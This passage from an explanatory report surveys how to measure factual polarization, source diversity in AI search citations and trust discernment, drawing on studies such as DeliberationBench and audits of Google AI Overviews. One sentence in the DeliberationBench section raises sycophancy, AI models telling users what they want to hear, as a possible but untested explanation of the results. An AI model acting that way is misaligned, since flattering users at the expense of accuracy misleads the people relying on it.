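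If two groups are the same size, their average error is at least half the gap between their beliefs. A wider gap therefore raises the minimum possible error, but the actual error may not increase, because it may already have been far above that minimum.

Suppose the richest 1 percent pay 40 percent of a country's income tax. The country has two equally large parties. Supporters of one believe the share is 20 percent, and supporters of the other believe it is 30 percent. After a year of news coverage, their estimates are 25 and 45 percent. The gap between the parties has doubled from 10 points to 20, but both are closer to the truth, and the average error has fallen from 15 points to 10.

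Splitting the squared error, as with the inflation forecasts, shows what happened. If everyone within a party gives the same answer, the split is:

mean squared error = (overall mean − truth)² + (gap / 2)²

The first part is the error that the parties share, and the second comes from the gap between them.

| Beliefs of the two parties (truth = 40) | Gap | Average error | Squared error from shared bias | Squared error from the gap |
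|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 10 | 15 | 225 | 25 |
| 25 and 45 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 30 | 900 | 0 |

News coverage increased the part due to the gap by 75 but reduced the shared part by 200. The society in the last row, where everyone agrees on a falsehood, has no polarization and the largest error in the table.

People can agree on something false. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was usually responsible, which created disagreement but made medicine more accurate. A measure that counted disagreement as damage would have recorded the start of this correction as a decline. AI could instead reduce disagreement without making beliefs more accurate. If supporters of both parties began asking the same chatbot, the gap between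 their beliefs would probably shrink whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

Survey evidence also suggests that accuracy and polarization don't have to move in opposite directions. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) used 2017 survey data to compare 743 American state and local government officials with members of the public on eight topics, including voter fraud, climate change and unemployment. Accuracy was scored from 0 to 1, and a numerical estimate out of 100 lost 0.01 for each point of error.

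The officials scored higher on average than the public on every topic, by 0.09 to 0.16, and the difference was statistically significant on five of the eight topics after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. But Democratic and Republican officials were generally about as far apart as Democrats and Republicans in the public, and on voter fraud they were further apart. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show what happens to a society as it becomes better informed. Lee and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Jerit and Barabas, who found in 2012 that greater media coverage made facts better known, but mainly among people whose party the facts favoured, so accuracy and polarization rose together.

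Accuracy scores alone can also hide polarization. If the truth is 40 and two parties believe 25 and 55, both score 0.85 despite the 30-point gap between them. A study of factual polarization should report the right answer alongside each group's average answer, to show the size and direction of each group's error. It should also record how confident people are, since someone who is guessing will probably accept a correction more easily than someone who is sure. Asking again after new evidence comes out would show whether the groups correct their errors.

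### How surveys test factual knowledge

To measure accuracy, a survey can ask questions with known answers and count the correct responses. Some of these will be lucky guesses. If a question has two choices and 70 percent of people answer correctly, the 30 percent who were wrong should be about half of those who guessed. That means 60 percent guessed and only 40 percent knew. With k choices, the correction is:

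share who know = share correct − share wrong / (k − 1)

This assumes that people guess at random, which is doubtful in politics. Someone who doesn't know whether unemployment rose under a president may choose the answer that suits their party. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, call this partisan guessing and distinguish it from partisan cheerleading, in which people knowingly give a wrong answer to support their side. Both make the parties' beliefs look further apart than they are, but cheerleading makes people look less informed than they are, while guessing makes them look more informed.

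In a 2017 experiment, Shen and colleagues asked nine questions on subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming. One version imitated commercial polls by leaving out a "don't know" option, supplying background information and mentioning that some people believed the wrong answer. People given this version were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the right answer suited their party. The gap was 21 points in a version that offered "don't know", discouraged guessing and omitted the mention of other people's beliefs. Removing only that mention had not reduced the gap, so the decline probably came from the "don't know" option and the request not to guess.

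Another group rated statements from 0 ("definitely false") to 10 ("definitely true"), and the researchers counted only complete certainty in the right answer as knowledge. This reduced the partisan gap to about 10 points. But such a strict standard can shrink a gap because hardly anyone meets it. In a second survey, no more than about 2 percent of people met it on three of the four questions, so the parties could not have been far apart on those. The reduction from 35 points to 21 is better evidence that question design exaggerates partisan differences.

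Small changes in a question's wording can also change the measured partisan gap. In a 2012 survey, the researchers asked whether unemployment had gone up or down since the 2010 elections. The question described these to some people as the elections "when Republicans regained control of the U.S. Congress", and to others as the elections in which Democrats kept the Senate. Mentioning the Democrats instead of the Republicans widened the partisan gap by about 16 points. If a poll changed its wording in this way around the time of a chatbot's launch, analysts could easily mistake the result for an effect of AI.

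Researchers can discourage cheerleading by paying respondents for correct answers. *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2021) used such payments and found that cheerleading did inflate partisan divides. But in a July 2020 survey about COVID-19, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* found that the divides persisted even when wrong answers cost people money, which suggests that many of the differences in belief were genuine. A narrower gap after payment also does not necessarily mean that answers are more accurate. A review by Bullock and Lenz, quoted by Lee and colleagues, concluded that payments clearly reduce partisan differences but less clearly improve accuracy.

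Payment also gives people a reason to look up the answers. Researchers can ask them to promise not to, set a time limit, or add a question so obscure that almost anyone who gets it right must have looked it up. Peterson and Iyengar instead allowed people to search before answering. Testing people from memory measures what they can bring to a conversation or a polling booth, while letting them search measures what they can find out when they try. Both are useful, but an online survey mixes them if some respondents consult a chatbot. Researchers could separate them by randomly assigning respondents in each round to answer with or without help, although they would still have to rely partly on respondents' honesty.

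### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied how AI conversations affect policy opinions. Each of 4,088 American participants rated several proposals from 0 to 10, talked with one of six AI models, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek V3.1, and then rated the proposals again. About three-quarters of participants, chosen at random, discussed the proposals, while the rest, the control group, talked about travel.

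The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts. Hewitt and colleagues use these polls as a standard for good influence, since people who disagree about a policy may still agree that this process is a fair way to change minds. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as they had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern.

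Whether AI conversations appear to have increased polarization depends on the measure and the comparison. The standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 on questions about US politics and by 0.10 on questions about chatbots. This increase from before to after the conversations was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed (+0.03, p = 0.71).

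Answering the same questions twice can change people's answers, so comparing participants with a control group is a better test of whether discussing the proposals had an effect than comparing their own answers before and after. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) shows this in two large online deliberative polls. In the 2022 poll, the variance of opinions on the median question fell by 4.0 percent among people who deliberated and by 6.8 percent among people who only filled in the survey twice. Deliberation therefore appears to have slightly increased disagreement, although the first figure alone looks like convergence. In the 2023 poll, variance fell by 9.3 percent with deliberation and by 5.8 percent without it, which suggests that deliberation reduced disagreement.

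In DeliberationBench, a p-value of 0.07 means that a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time if discussing the proposals affected the spread of opinions no more than talking about travel did. The result is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5 percent threshold. It also isn't evidence that there was no effect, especially since the control group was small.

The standard deviation can rise while the party gap stays the same if people move apart within each party. For example, suppose two Democrats both rate a proposal 7 and two Republicans both rate it 3. After talking with a chatbot, the Democrats rate it 6 and 8 and the Republicans 2 and 4. The party gap is still 4, but the standard deviation has risen from 2 to about 2.2.

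Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, may explain why the conversations didn't bring people closer together, but they did not test this. If models simply reinforced each user's existing view, the party gap should have widened too, at least on issues that divide the parties. However, 36 of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, a topic on which opinions probably depend less on party.

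In the human polls, by contrast, the standard deviation on the same proposals fell by 0.13 and the party gap by 0.31 (p = 0.02). One of the four polls, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in 2019. Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of its 47 proposals as extremely polarized. The parties moved closer on 22 of these, and the change was significant on 20 compared with a control group. For example, the gap on a proposal to admit fewer refugees fell from 3.75 points to 2.33, mainly because Republican support dropped. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals, so the result also depends on the choice of questions.

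Affective polarization also fell relative to the control group, by 10 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. DeliberationBench has no comparable figure because it measured opinions about policies, not feelings towards the parties.

These results are not enough to conclude that people reduce polarization and AI does not. The voters in Dallas spent days with members of the other party, balanced materials and experts, while the AI conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The surveys also took place years apart, and nobody randomly assigned participants to talk with people or with AI. A fairer test would randomly assign people to discuss the same proposals for the same length of time, either with a chatbot or with each other. It would also include factual questions, as in the separate trials of chatbots and political knowledge, because people can converge on a policy without becoming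 better informed about it.

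## Diversity of information sources

People's beliefs may converge because they have started getting their information from the same places. Source diversity means how many distinct sources supply information and how evenly people spread their attention across them. Researchers can study part of it without a survey by counting links. Many have done so since Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ordinary search links. Their results conflict, partly because they count different things.

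### What there is to count

A study can count the sources available, the sources an answer cites, or the sources a person reads. It can also measure how varied the content is, regardless of source. For example, a city might have thirty news sites, of which a chatbot's answer about the mayor cites eight and a resident satisfied with the answer opens none. If all eight sites rewrote the same press release, their content varies very little. Content can also become more alike without any change in sources, for example if residents all used the same AI tool to write their petitions to the mayor.

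The simplest measure is the number of distinct domains (a domain is a website's address, such as bbc.com). It gives a site with a million readers the same weight as a site with one. Three other indices use pᵢ, the share of all citations or reading that goes to source i:

Herfindahl index = Σ pᵢ²

Shannon entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Gini index = (2 Σ i × pᵢ) / n − (n + 1) / n

For the Gini index, the n sources must be in order from the smallest share to the largest.

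The Herfindahl index is the chance that two citations picked at random go to the same source. It equals 1 if one source gets all the citations and 1/n if n sources have equal shares. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) therefore uses its reciprocal as an "effective number of domains". Entropy rises with diversity and gives small sources more weight than the Herfindahl index does. The Gini index measures only inequality, from 0 when all sources have equal shares to nearly 1 when a few have almost all the citations.

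Suppose 100 people each read three sources that nobody else reads, and then a new search tool gives all of them the same six. The number of sources per person doubles, but the number of distinct sources across the group falls from 300 to 6, and the Herfindahl index of concentration rises from 1/300 to 1/6. Researchers who studied only individual answers would find a gain in diversity and miss the large loss across the group.

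| Pattern of reading | Distinct sources | Herfindahl index | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people read three different sources each | 300 | 0.003 | 5.70 | 0 |
| 100 people read the same six sources | 6 | 0.167 | 1.79 | 0 |
| One source has half of all reading and 50 others have 1 percent each | 51 | 0.255 | 2.65 | 0.48 |

The Gini index stays at zero despite the loss, because the sources have equal shares before and after. If the researcher also counted the abandoned sources, each with a share of zero, the index would rise to 0.98.

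The indices can even move in opposite directions. If an AI system cites ten sites ten times each, the Herfindahl index is 0.1 and the Gini index is 0. If it then also cites 100 small sites once each, the Herfindahl index falls to 0.03, which indicates more diversity, but the Gini index rises to 0.41, which indicates more inequality. Real AI citations include many sites that appear only once, so a high Gini index may partly reflect a wide range of minor sources.

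### The worldwide spread of AI Overviews

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran about 12,000 English-language Google searches in 2024 and repeated them in 2025, collecting 2.8 million ordinary and AI results across 243 countries. Because the wording stayed the same, any increase in AI answers came from changes Google made and not from changes in how people search.

AI Overviews spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in autumn 2025, although the 2024 searches covered only the seven countries where Google publicly offered the feature. By 2025, AI answers appeared on 55 to 70 percent of the searches in most countries that had the feature, but on only 7.4 percent in Iceland. In the United States, the share rose from 42 to 67 percent. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had no AI Overviews. These figures help establish who was exposed and when, but people in France could still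 use other AI systems.

Aral and colleagues ran two sets of searches about ten months apart and found that the share of Covid searches with an AI answer rose from 1 to 66 percent. Only 74 of the queries were about Covid. They describe the change as happening "almost overnight" and link it to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025 against government efforts to restrict online misinformation, but their data can't show when the change happened or whether the order caused it.

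Aral and colleagues also compared the sources and content of AI Overviews with those of ordinary results. AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited domains and less often to the "long tail" of less popular ones. But they also report that domains missing from their list of the million most visited made up a larger share of the domains cited by AI Overviews (23.3 percent) than of those in ordinary results (21.2 percent). The main comparison averages the shares within each search, which may explain the discrepancy.

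To measure the variety of content, the researchers used a language model to represent the meaning of each sentence or bullet point in an AI answer as a list of numbers. They then calculated the average distance between all pairs of these lists. For ordinary search, they did the same with the text snippets on the first page of results. AI answers were less varied in every subject category, even after software had paraphrased both kinds of text to remove differences in writing style.

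Some of this variety may be of little use to the reader. Ordinary results for "jaguar speed" might describe a cat, a car and a football team, and a reader who wanted the cat would lose nothing if an AI answer omitted the other two. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) used a different test. They listed the concepts that came up for each query and counted how many each search engine covered. Ordinary Google results covered 78 percent on average, and five AI systems covered between 71 and 78 percent. Ordinary search did better on ambiguous or badly worded queries. Where the engines agreed least, it covered 67 percent of concepts and AI Overviews covered 55 percent.

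Aral and colleagues also found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones, based on ratings from the site Media Bias/Fact Check. But only about a fifth of the domains had a rating, and the researchers counted medium-credibility sources as low.

None of this shows which sources people read. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15 percent when one didn't. The comparison isn't causal, because the searches that trigger summaries differ from those that don't. But it fits other evidence, such as Wikipedia's loss of traffic to AI Overviews, that an answer's citations are a poor guide to the sources people visit.

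### Audits that found less popular sources

Several other audits found that AI search cites less popular sites than ordinary search does. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. The 1,000 most popular domains supplied 37.8 percent of Google's ordinary results, 36.5 percent of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9 percent of those cited by Google's Gemini model. The gap was wider for the first source in each list, with shares of 52.7, 40.0 and 32.6 percent. Kirsten and colleagues found that the 1,000 most popular domains made up 38 percent of the domains in ordinary results and 34 percent of those in AI Overviews. On average, 27 percent of the domains that AI Overviews used did not appear in the first 100 ordinary results.

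*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines cited an average of 3.4 domains per answer, compared with 7.3 for ordinary search, but their Gini indices across all queries were lower, meaning that their citations as a whole were more evenly spread. This is the reverse of the example with 100 readers. Only Gemini and Grok, which also cited the fewest sources, had Gini indices that differed from both Google's and Bing's by a statistically significant amount.

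The comparison also depends on which ordinary search engine is used as the baseline. The median popularity rank of the domains Google cited was 746, where 1 is the most popular site. Five of the six AI engines cited less popular sites than Google, with medians between 1,362 and 3,912, while ChatGPT's median was 713. Bing's median was 2,412, so three AI engines cited more popular sites than Bing and three cited less popular ones.

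*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) contradicts Aral and colleagues most clearly. It covers 55,393 trending searches from the United States, run in spring 2026. The five most common websites supplied 20 percent of the citations in AI Overviews but 47 percent of the links on the first page of results. The sources in AI Overviews were also more credible on average, scoring 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the first page.

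### Why the audits disagree

*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, November 2026) explains why citation figures can differ without any of them being wrong. Each figure is the average probability that a source appears across a set of queries, dates and access routes, such as an app or a data provider. Studies use different sets and repeat their queries a different number of times. The AI engine may also turn one query into several searches, which outsiders can't fully observe. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells such measurements, but their paper uses a failed study of their own as an example.

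How often a search produces an AI answer depends heavily on the choice of queries. Aral and colleagues mostly used collections of general questions, and two-thirds of their US searches in 2025 produced one. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sports, and only 13.7 percent did, so their results on sources describe a small and unusual group of searches. Aral and colleagues also gave countries roughly equal weight, so an English search from Rwanda counted about as much as one from the United States. The other audits searched mainly or entirely from the United States.

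Studies also count sources differently. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) counts a domain once per answer even if the answer cites several of its pages, whereas Xu and colleagues count every link. Xu and colleagues also compared 7,583 AI Overviews with 241,710 first-page links, or about 32 per page, while Grossman and colleagues averaged fewer than nine ordinary results. The extra links in Xu and colleagues' data probably include videos and social media posts from a few large sites, which would make ordinary search look more concentrated.

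The number of queries also affects the Gini index. A single answer that cites eight different domains once each has a Gini index of 0. With more queries, some domains recur and the index usually rises, so values from small and large studies are not directly comparable.

Even studies of the same product can differ on how concentrated its citations are. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that the most common domain supplied 13.6 percent of the citations from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reported 28.6 percent for Doubao's app.

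AI engines also change their sources from one run to the next. When Mehri and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same query twice on the same occasion, only 30 percent of the domains in either answer appeared in both. For runs on different days, the overlap was 28 percent, so nearly all the turnover between days was random variation. A study that runs each query once per day can't separate this variation from a real change. Combining several runs also changes the measurement, because it increases the number of sources counted. For example, a site that appears in 30 percent of runs has a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of appearing at least once in three.

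This randomness may increase diversity across a population, since two people who ask the same question can get different sources. But it can also give them different answers. Kirsten and colleagues asked Google whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The AI Overview answered no, and five minutes later it answered yes.

Publishers and AI companies also influence which sources chatbots cite. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. All of them had told Google not to use their pages in Gemini, so publishers' decisions partly explain why Gemini cites less popular sources. Some AI companies favour their own sites. Wenxin, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, took 20 percent of its citations from Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao. Twenty domains supplied 70.8 percent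 of Wenxin's citations but only 20.5 percent of those from its competitor DeepSeek. An index of citations also leaves out answers that cite nothing, which made up 82 percent of Grok's answers and 38 percent of Gemini's in the audit by Zhang and colleagues.

Three audits using the same popularity ranking suggest that, for searches from the United States, AI search cites somewhat less popular sites than Google's ordinary results. The difference is small for AI Overviews, whose share of sources from the top 1,000 domains is 1 to 4 percentage points lower. The worldwide result of Aral and colleagues could still be right for other countries.

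### When diversity improves accuracy

A wider range of sources is good for epistemic health if it helps people form accurate beliefs. Suppose many sources estimate the size of a crowd. Their errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ². If each person averages the estimates they read, and a researcher then averages everyone's answers, the error variance of the result is

σ² × Σ pᵢ² = σ² × Herfindahl index

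Under these conditions, the Herfindahl index measures how much error is left after averaging. When the 100 readers switch from three separate sources each to the same six, each person's error variance falls from σ²/3 to σ²/6, but the error variance of the group's average rises from σ²/300 to σ²/6, which is 50 times as large. As in the example of 101 people copying one chatbot, the group becomes less accurate even though each person becomes more accurate.

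Real sources often rely on the same reports, so their errors are correlated, as those of the AI forecasters were. With a correlation of ρ between every pair, the group's error variance is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × Herfindahl index]

With a correlation of 0.5, the switch to six sources raises the group's error variance by only 16 percent, from about 0.50σ² to 0.58σ². If all 300 original sources had reprinted one news agency's estimate, the correlation would be 1 and the group would lose no accuracy by switching to six sources that did the same.

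Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence. If three news outlets are each right 80 percent of the time and investigate independently, they are right 98 percent of the time when they all agree. If two of them copied the third, they are right only 80 percent of the time when they agree.

A list of citations doesn't show how many independent reports support a claim. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua scheduled for later that night. Google's AI Overview named Paul the winner and cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews and found that 11 percent lacked support in the cited pages they could retrieve. The quality of the sources was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claim.

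Even pages from different websites may come from the same few AI models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) gave four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text. Of the pages they could read, the detector classified about 16 percent as AI-generated. This is probably an underestimate, since the detector missed almost a third of articles from sites that reportedly publish AI-written text.

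| Engine | Citations per answer | Gini index | AI-generated share of readable pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 0.648 | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 0.595 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 0.563 | 9.4% |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 0.492 | 27.8% |

Copilot spread its citations most evenly and cited the largest share of AI-generated pages, while ChatGPT had the least even spread and the smallest share. Four engines are too few to establish a general pattern, but 97 percent of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most-cited domains. An engine that cites more of the less-cited domains may therefore add less independent information than expected from the number of domains it cites.

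Adding independent sources can also make a group less accurate if the new sources are unreliable. A majority of three independent outlets that are each right 80 percent of the time is right about 90 percent of the time. With two more outlets that are right only half the time, the majority of five is right about 82 percent of the time. A reader who knew which two were unreliable could ignore them and return to about 90 percent. Concentrating on a few good sources can therefore be better than spreading attention evenly. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, government websites received a third of the citations that went to the 25 most-cited domains. Someone asking about a vaccine schedule is probably better served by a health agency than by twenty blogs.

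## Whether people trust reliable sources

Having many sources matters less if readers can tell the good ones from the bad. Trust accuracy is the degree to which people trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones. Most polls instead measure the level of trust, which is how much people trust sources overall. Someone who believes everything and someone who believes nothing have opposite levels of trust, but neither trusts a careful newspaper more than a hoax site.

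### Suspicion and judgment

Researchers can measure trust accuracy by showing people a mix of reliable and unreliable items, such as news stories, and asking which ones they trust. The simplest score is discernment, the share of reliable items people trust minus the share of unreliable items they trust.

A finer analysis uses signal detection theory, which assumes that each item gives the reader an impression of its reliability. The theory models impressions of reliable and unreliable items as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for reliable items. The reader trusts every item whose impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the centres, in the same units, so a positive value means that the reader leans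 towards distrust.

If H is the share of reliable items that people trust and F is the share of unreliable ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84, because 80 percent of the curve lies below 0.84.

Suppose people trust 80 percent of reliable items and 40 percent of unreliable ones, and a few years later they trust 60 and 20 percent. At first, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. Later it is 0.25 − (−0.84), also about 1.1. Only c has changed, from −0.29 to 0.29. People have become more suspicious of both kinds of item but no better or worse at telling them apart.

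The table compares this change with two others that could have happened instead. It assumes that half of all items are reliable.

| Population | Trust in reliable items | Trust in unreliable items | Trust in all items | Discernment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Later, more suspicious | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points | 1.1 | 0.29 |
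| Later, worse judgment | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 0 | 0.25 |
| Later, better judgment | 75% | 5% | 40% | 70 points | 2.3 | 0.49 |

The standard poll question, "How much do you trust the media?", measures roughly what the fourth column shows. Trust falls from 60 to 40 percent in all three cases, so a pollster would report the same decline whether people's judgment had stayed the same, collapsed or greatly improved. People also have to decide for themselves what "the media" means. One person may think of a local newspaper and another of a cable channel they dislike.

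Discernment and d′ don't always agree either. People who trust 95 percent of reliable items and 71 percent of unreliable ones also have a d′ of about 1.1, but their discernment is only 24 points. When people trust almost everything, the gap between the two rates can't be large, so a change in general trust can look like a change in judgment if a study reports only discernment.

Growing suspicion can do harm even if people's sensitivity, their ability to tell reliable items from unreliable ones, stays the same. Suppose people go from trusting 80 percent of reliable items and 40 percent of unreliable ones to trusting 60 and 20 percent. If 90 percent of the items they see are reliable, the share they judge correctly falls from 78 to 62 percent. If only 10 percent are reliable, it rises from 62 to 78 percent. Growing distrust would therefore be a sensible response to a large increase in AI-made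 falsehoods, but a harmful one if most of what people read is still true.

*Echoes of Doubt* reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults that tested explainer videos about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. The videos made participants more likely to call online news false but did not improve their ability to distinguish real news from false news.

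### How researchers decide which sources are reliable

To calculate any of these scores, researchers need to know which items are reliable, and the easiest method is to rate whole outlets. NewsGuard, an American company, scores news sites from 0 to 100 using nine criteria. Some of these concern openness rather than accuracy, such as whether a site discloses who owns it, so an outlet can lose points without publishing anything false.

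In 2023, the psychologist Hause Lin and others compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly, so different raters mostly put sites in a similar order. But researchers still have to choose where to draw the line between reliable and unreliable. A reader who trusts a site that scores 70 would be counted as right if the line is 60 and wrong if it is 80. Many sites, including most of those in the study by Aral and colleagues, have no rating.

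Experts could also agree because they share the same prejudices. Republican politicians accuse NewsGuard of bias against conservative outlets, and Consortium News, a site critical of American foreign policy, sued the company in 2023 over its rating. A 2019 study by the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand provides some evidence against a purely political explanation. They asked ordinary Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Their ratings, with Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers, although Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did. This supports the broad ranking of sites but doesn't show that any particular score is right.

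Rating a whole outlet also treats all its articles alike, so a reader who rightly doubts a mistaken article in a good newspaper counts as wrong. Fact-checks avoid this by judging single claims. Sian Lee and others at Pennsylvania State University reported in 2023 that Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, truly contradicted each other on only one of the 749 claims both had checked. However, fact-checkers choose claims that are prominent or look doubtful, so the share they find false is a poor measure of how often a source is wrong.

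An audit can estimate that rate by asking a source a fixed set of questions and marking every answer. Researchers mostly use this method for chatbots, and the results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at public broadcasters marked more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found major accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers, but a "significant issue" of some kind in almost half. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Its examples of errors range from naming Pope Francis as the current pope after his death to writing that a French politician lacked "experience" when the source had suggested a lack of "preparation". Because the broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, it would be useful for others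 to repeat the marking.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in an audit of four chatbots by the startup Forum AI, nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, responded by asking to review the underlying data. Trusting a chatbot's answer about an election would look fairly sensible if only factual errors counted, but reckless if bias and choice of sources counted too.

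### Newspaper readers and AI-generated pictures

Trust and behaviour can move in opposite directions. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which this happened, run with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and some website visitors through a pop-up, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94 percent were subscribers.

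About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The others saw similar real pictures and had to say which countries they were taken in. People got 28 percent of the questions right in the AI quiz and 88 percent in the other quiz. Afterwards, those who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 standard deviations more worried about misinformation than those who had taken the other one.

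They also trusted every source in the survey slightly less, on a scale from 0 to 3. ARD and ZDF are Germany's national public broadcasters, and *Bild* is a tabloid.

| Source | Average trust without the AI quiz | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| *Bild* | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
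| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

The main effect was a tiny but statistically significant drop in trust for each of the six sources. If the first two rows count as reliable sources and the other four as unreliable, trust fell by an average of 0.021 in the first group and 0.037 in the second, so the gap between them widened by less than 0.02 points. That is a very small gain in discernment at best, and the division is crude, since Instagram carries both good reporting and nonsense.

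Yet people who had taken the AI quiz used the newspaper more. In the roughly 6,000 cases where the researchers could link survey answers to reading records, daily visits rose by 2.5 percent relative to the other group over the next three days. The effect then shrank, and from the sixth day on it was not statistically significant. Five months later, the share of people still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, or roughly a third fewer cancellations.

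Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and compare outlets. AI fakes make every outlet less dependable, but they do less damage to one that can check its pictures. Readers trust that outlet a little less than before but have more reason to choose it, because the others have declined more. If the model is right, polls would show trust falling while readers moved towards a better source.

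Almost all of these readers already paid for the newspaper and gave it nearly the highest possible score. People who distrust the press may react differently. The quiz also taught readers about AI fakes without giving them an AI system to use, so the result concerns awareness of AI more than its adoption. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust, so the effect on attitudes may not last or may depend on when people take the quiz.

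Worry about misinformation can reduce trust in some news sources and increase it in others. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which reading news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more. Averaging trust across social media and print could have shown no change.

### Trust in chatbots whose accuracy keeps changing

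Few people say they trust chatbots for news or politics. In an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans, 12 percent trusted political information from AI chatbots at least most of the time, compared with 20 percent for social media and 37 percent for traditional media (Shin 2026, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*). In the 2026 international survey by Oxford's Reuters Institute, 20 percent of people trusted news from AI chatbots, including 44 percent of chatbot users and 17 percent of non-users. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, or they may have started using chatbots because they already trusted them.

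Whether any of these people are right depends on how accurate chatbots are, which can change within months. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested AI answers to common questions from American voters. In September and October 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of those from Google's AI search contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, States United found no errors from either.

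The accuracy of people's trust in a chatbot can change even if their habits don't. For example, one voter might always believe 90 percent of a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, while another believes 20 percent. When 8 percent of the answers are wrong, the first voter misjudges about 16 percent of all answers, by believing wrong ones or rejecting right ones, and the second misjudges about 75 percent. Once all the answers are right, the first voter misjudges 10 percent and the second 80 percent. The first voter's trust has become more accurate and the second's less accurate. A study that classed the chatbot as unreliable in 2025 and never updated the label would wrongly conclude that the first voter's trust had become less accurate and the second's more accurate.

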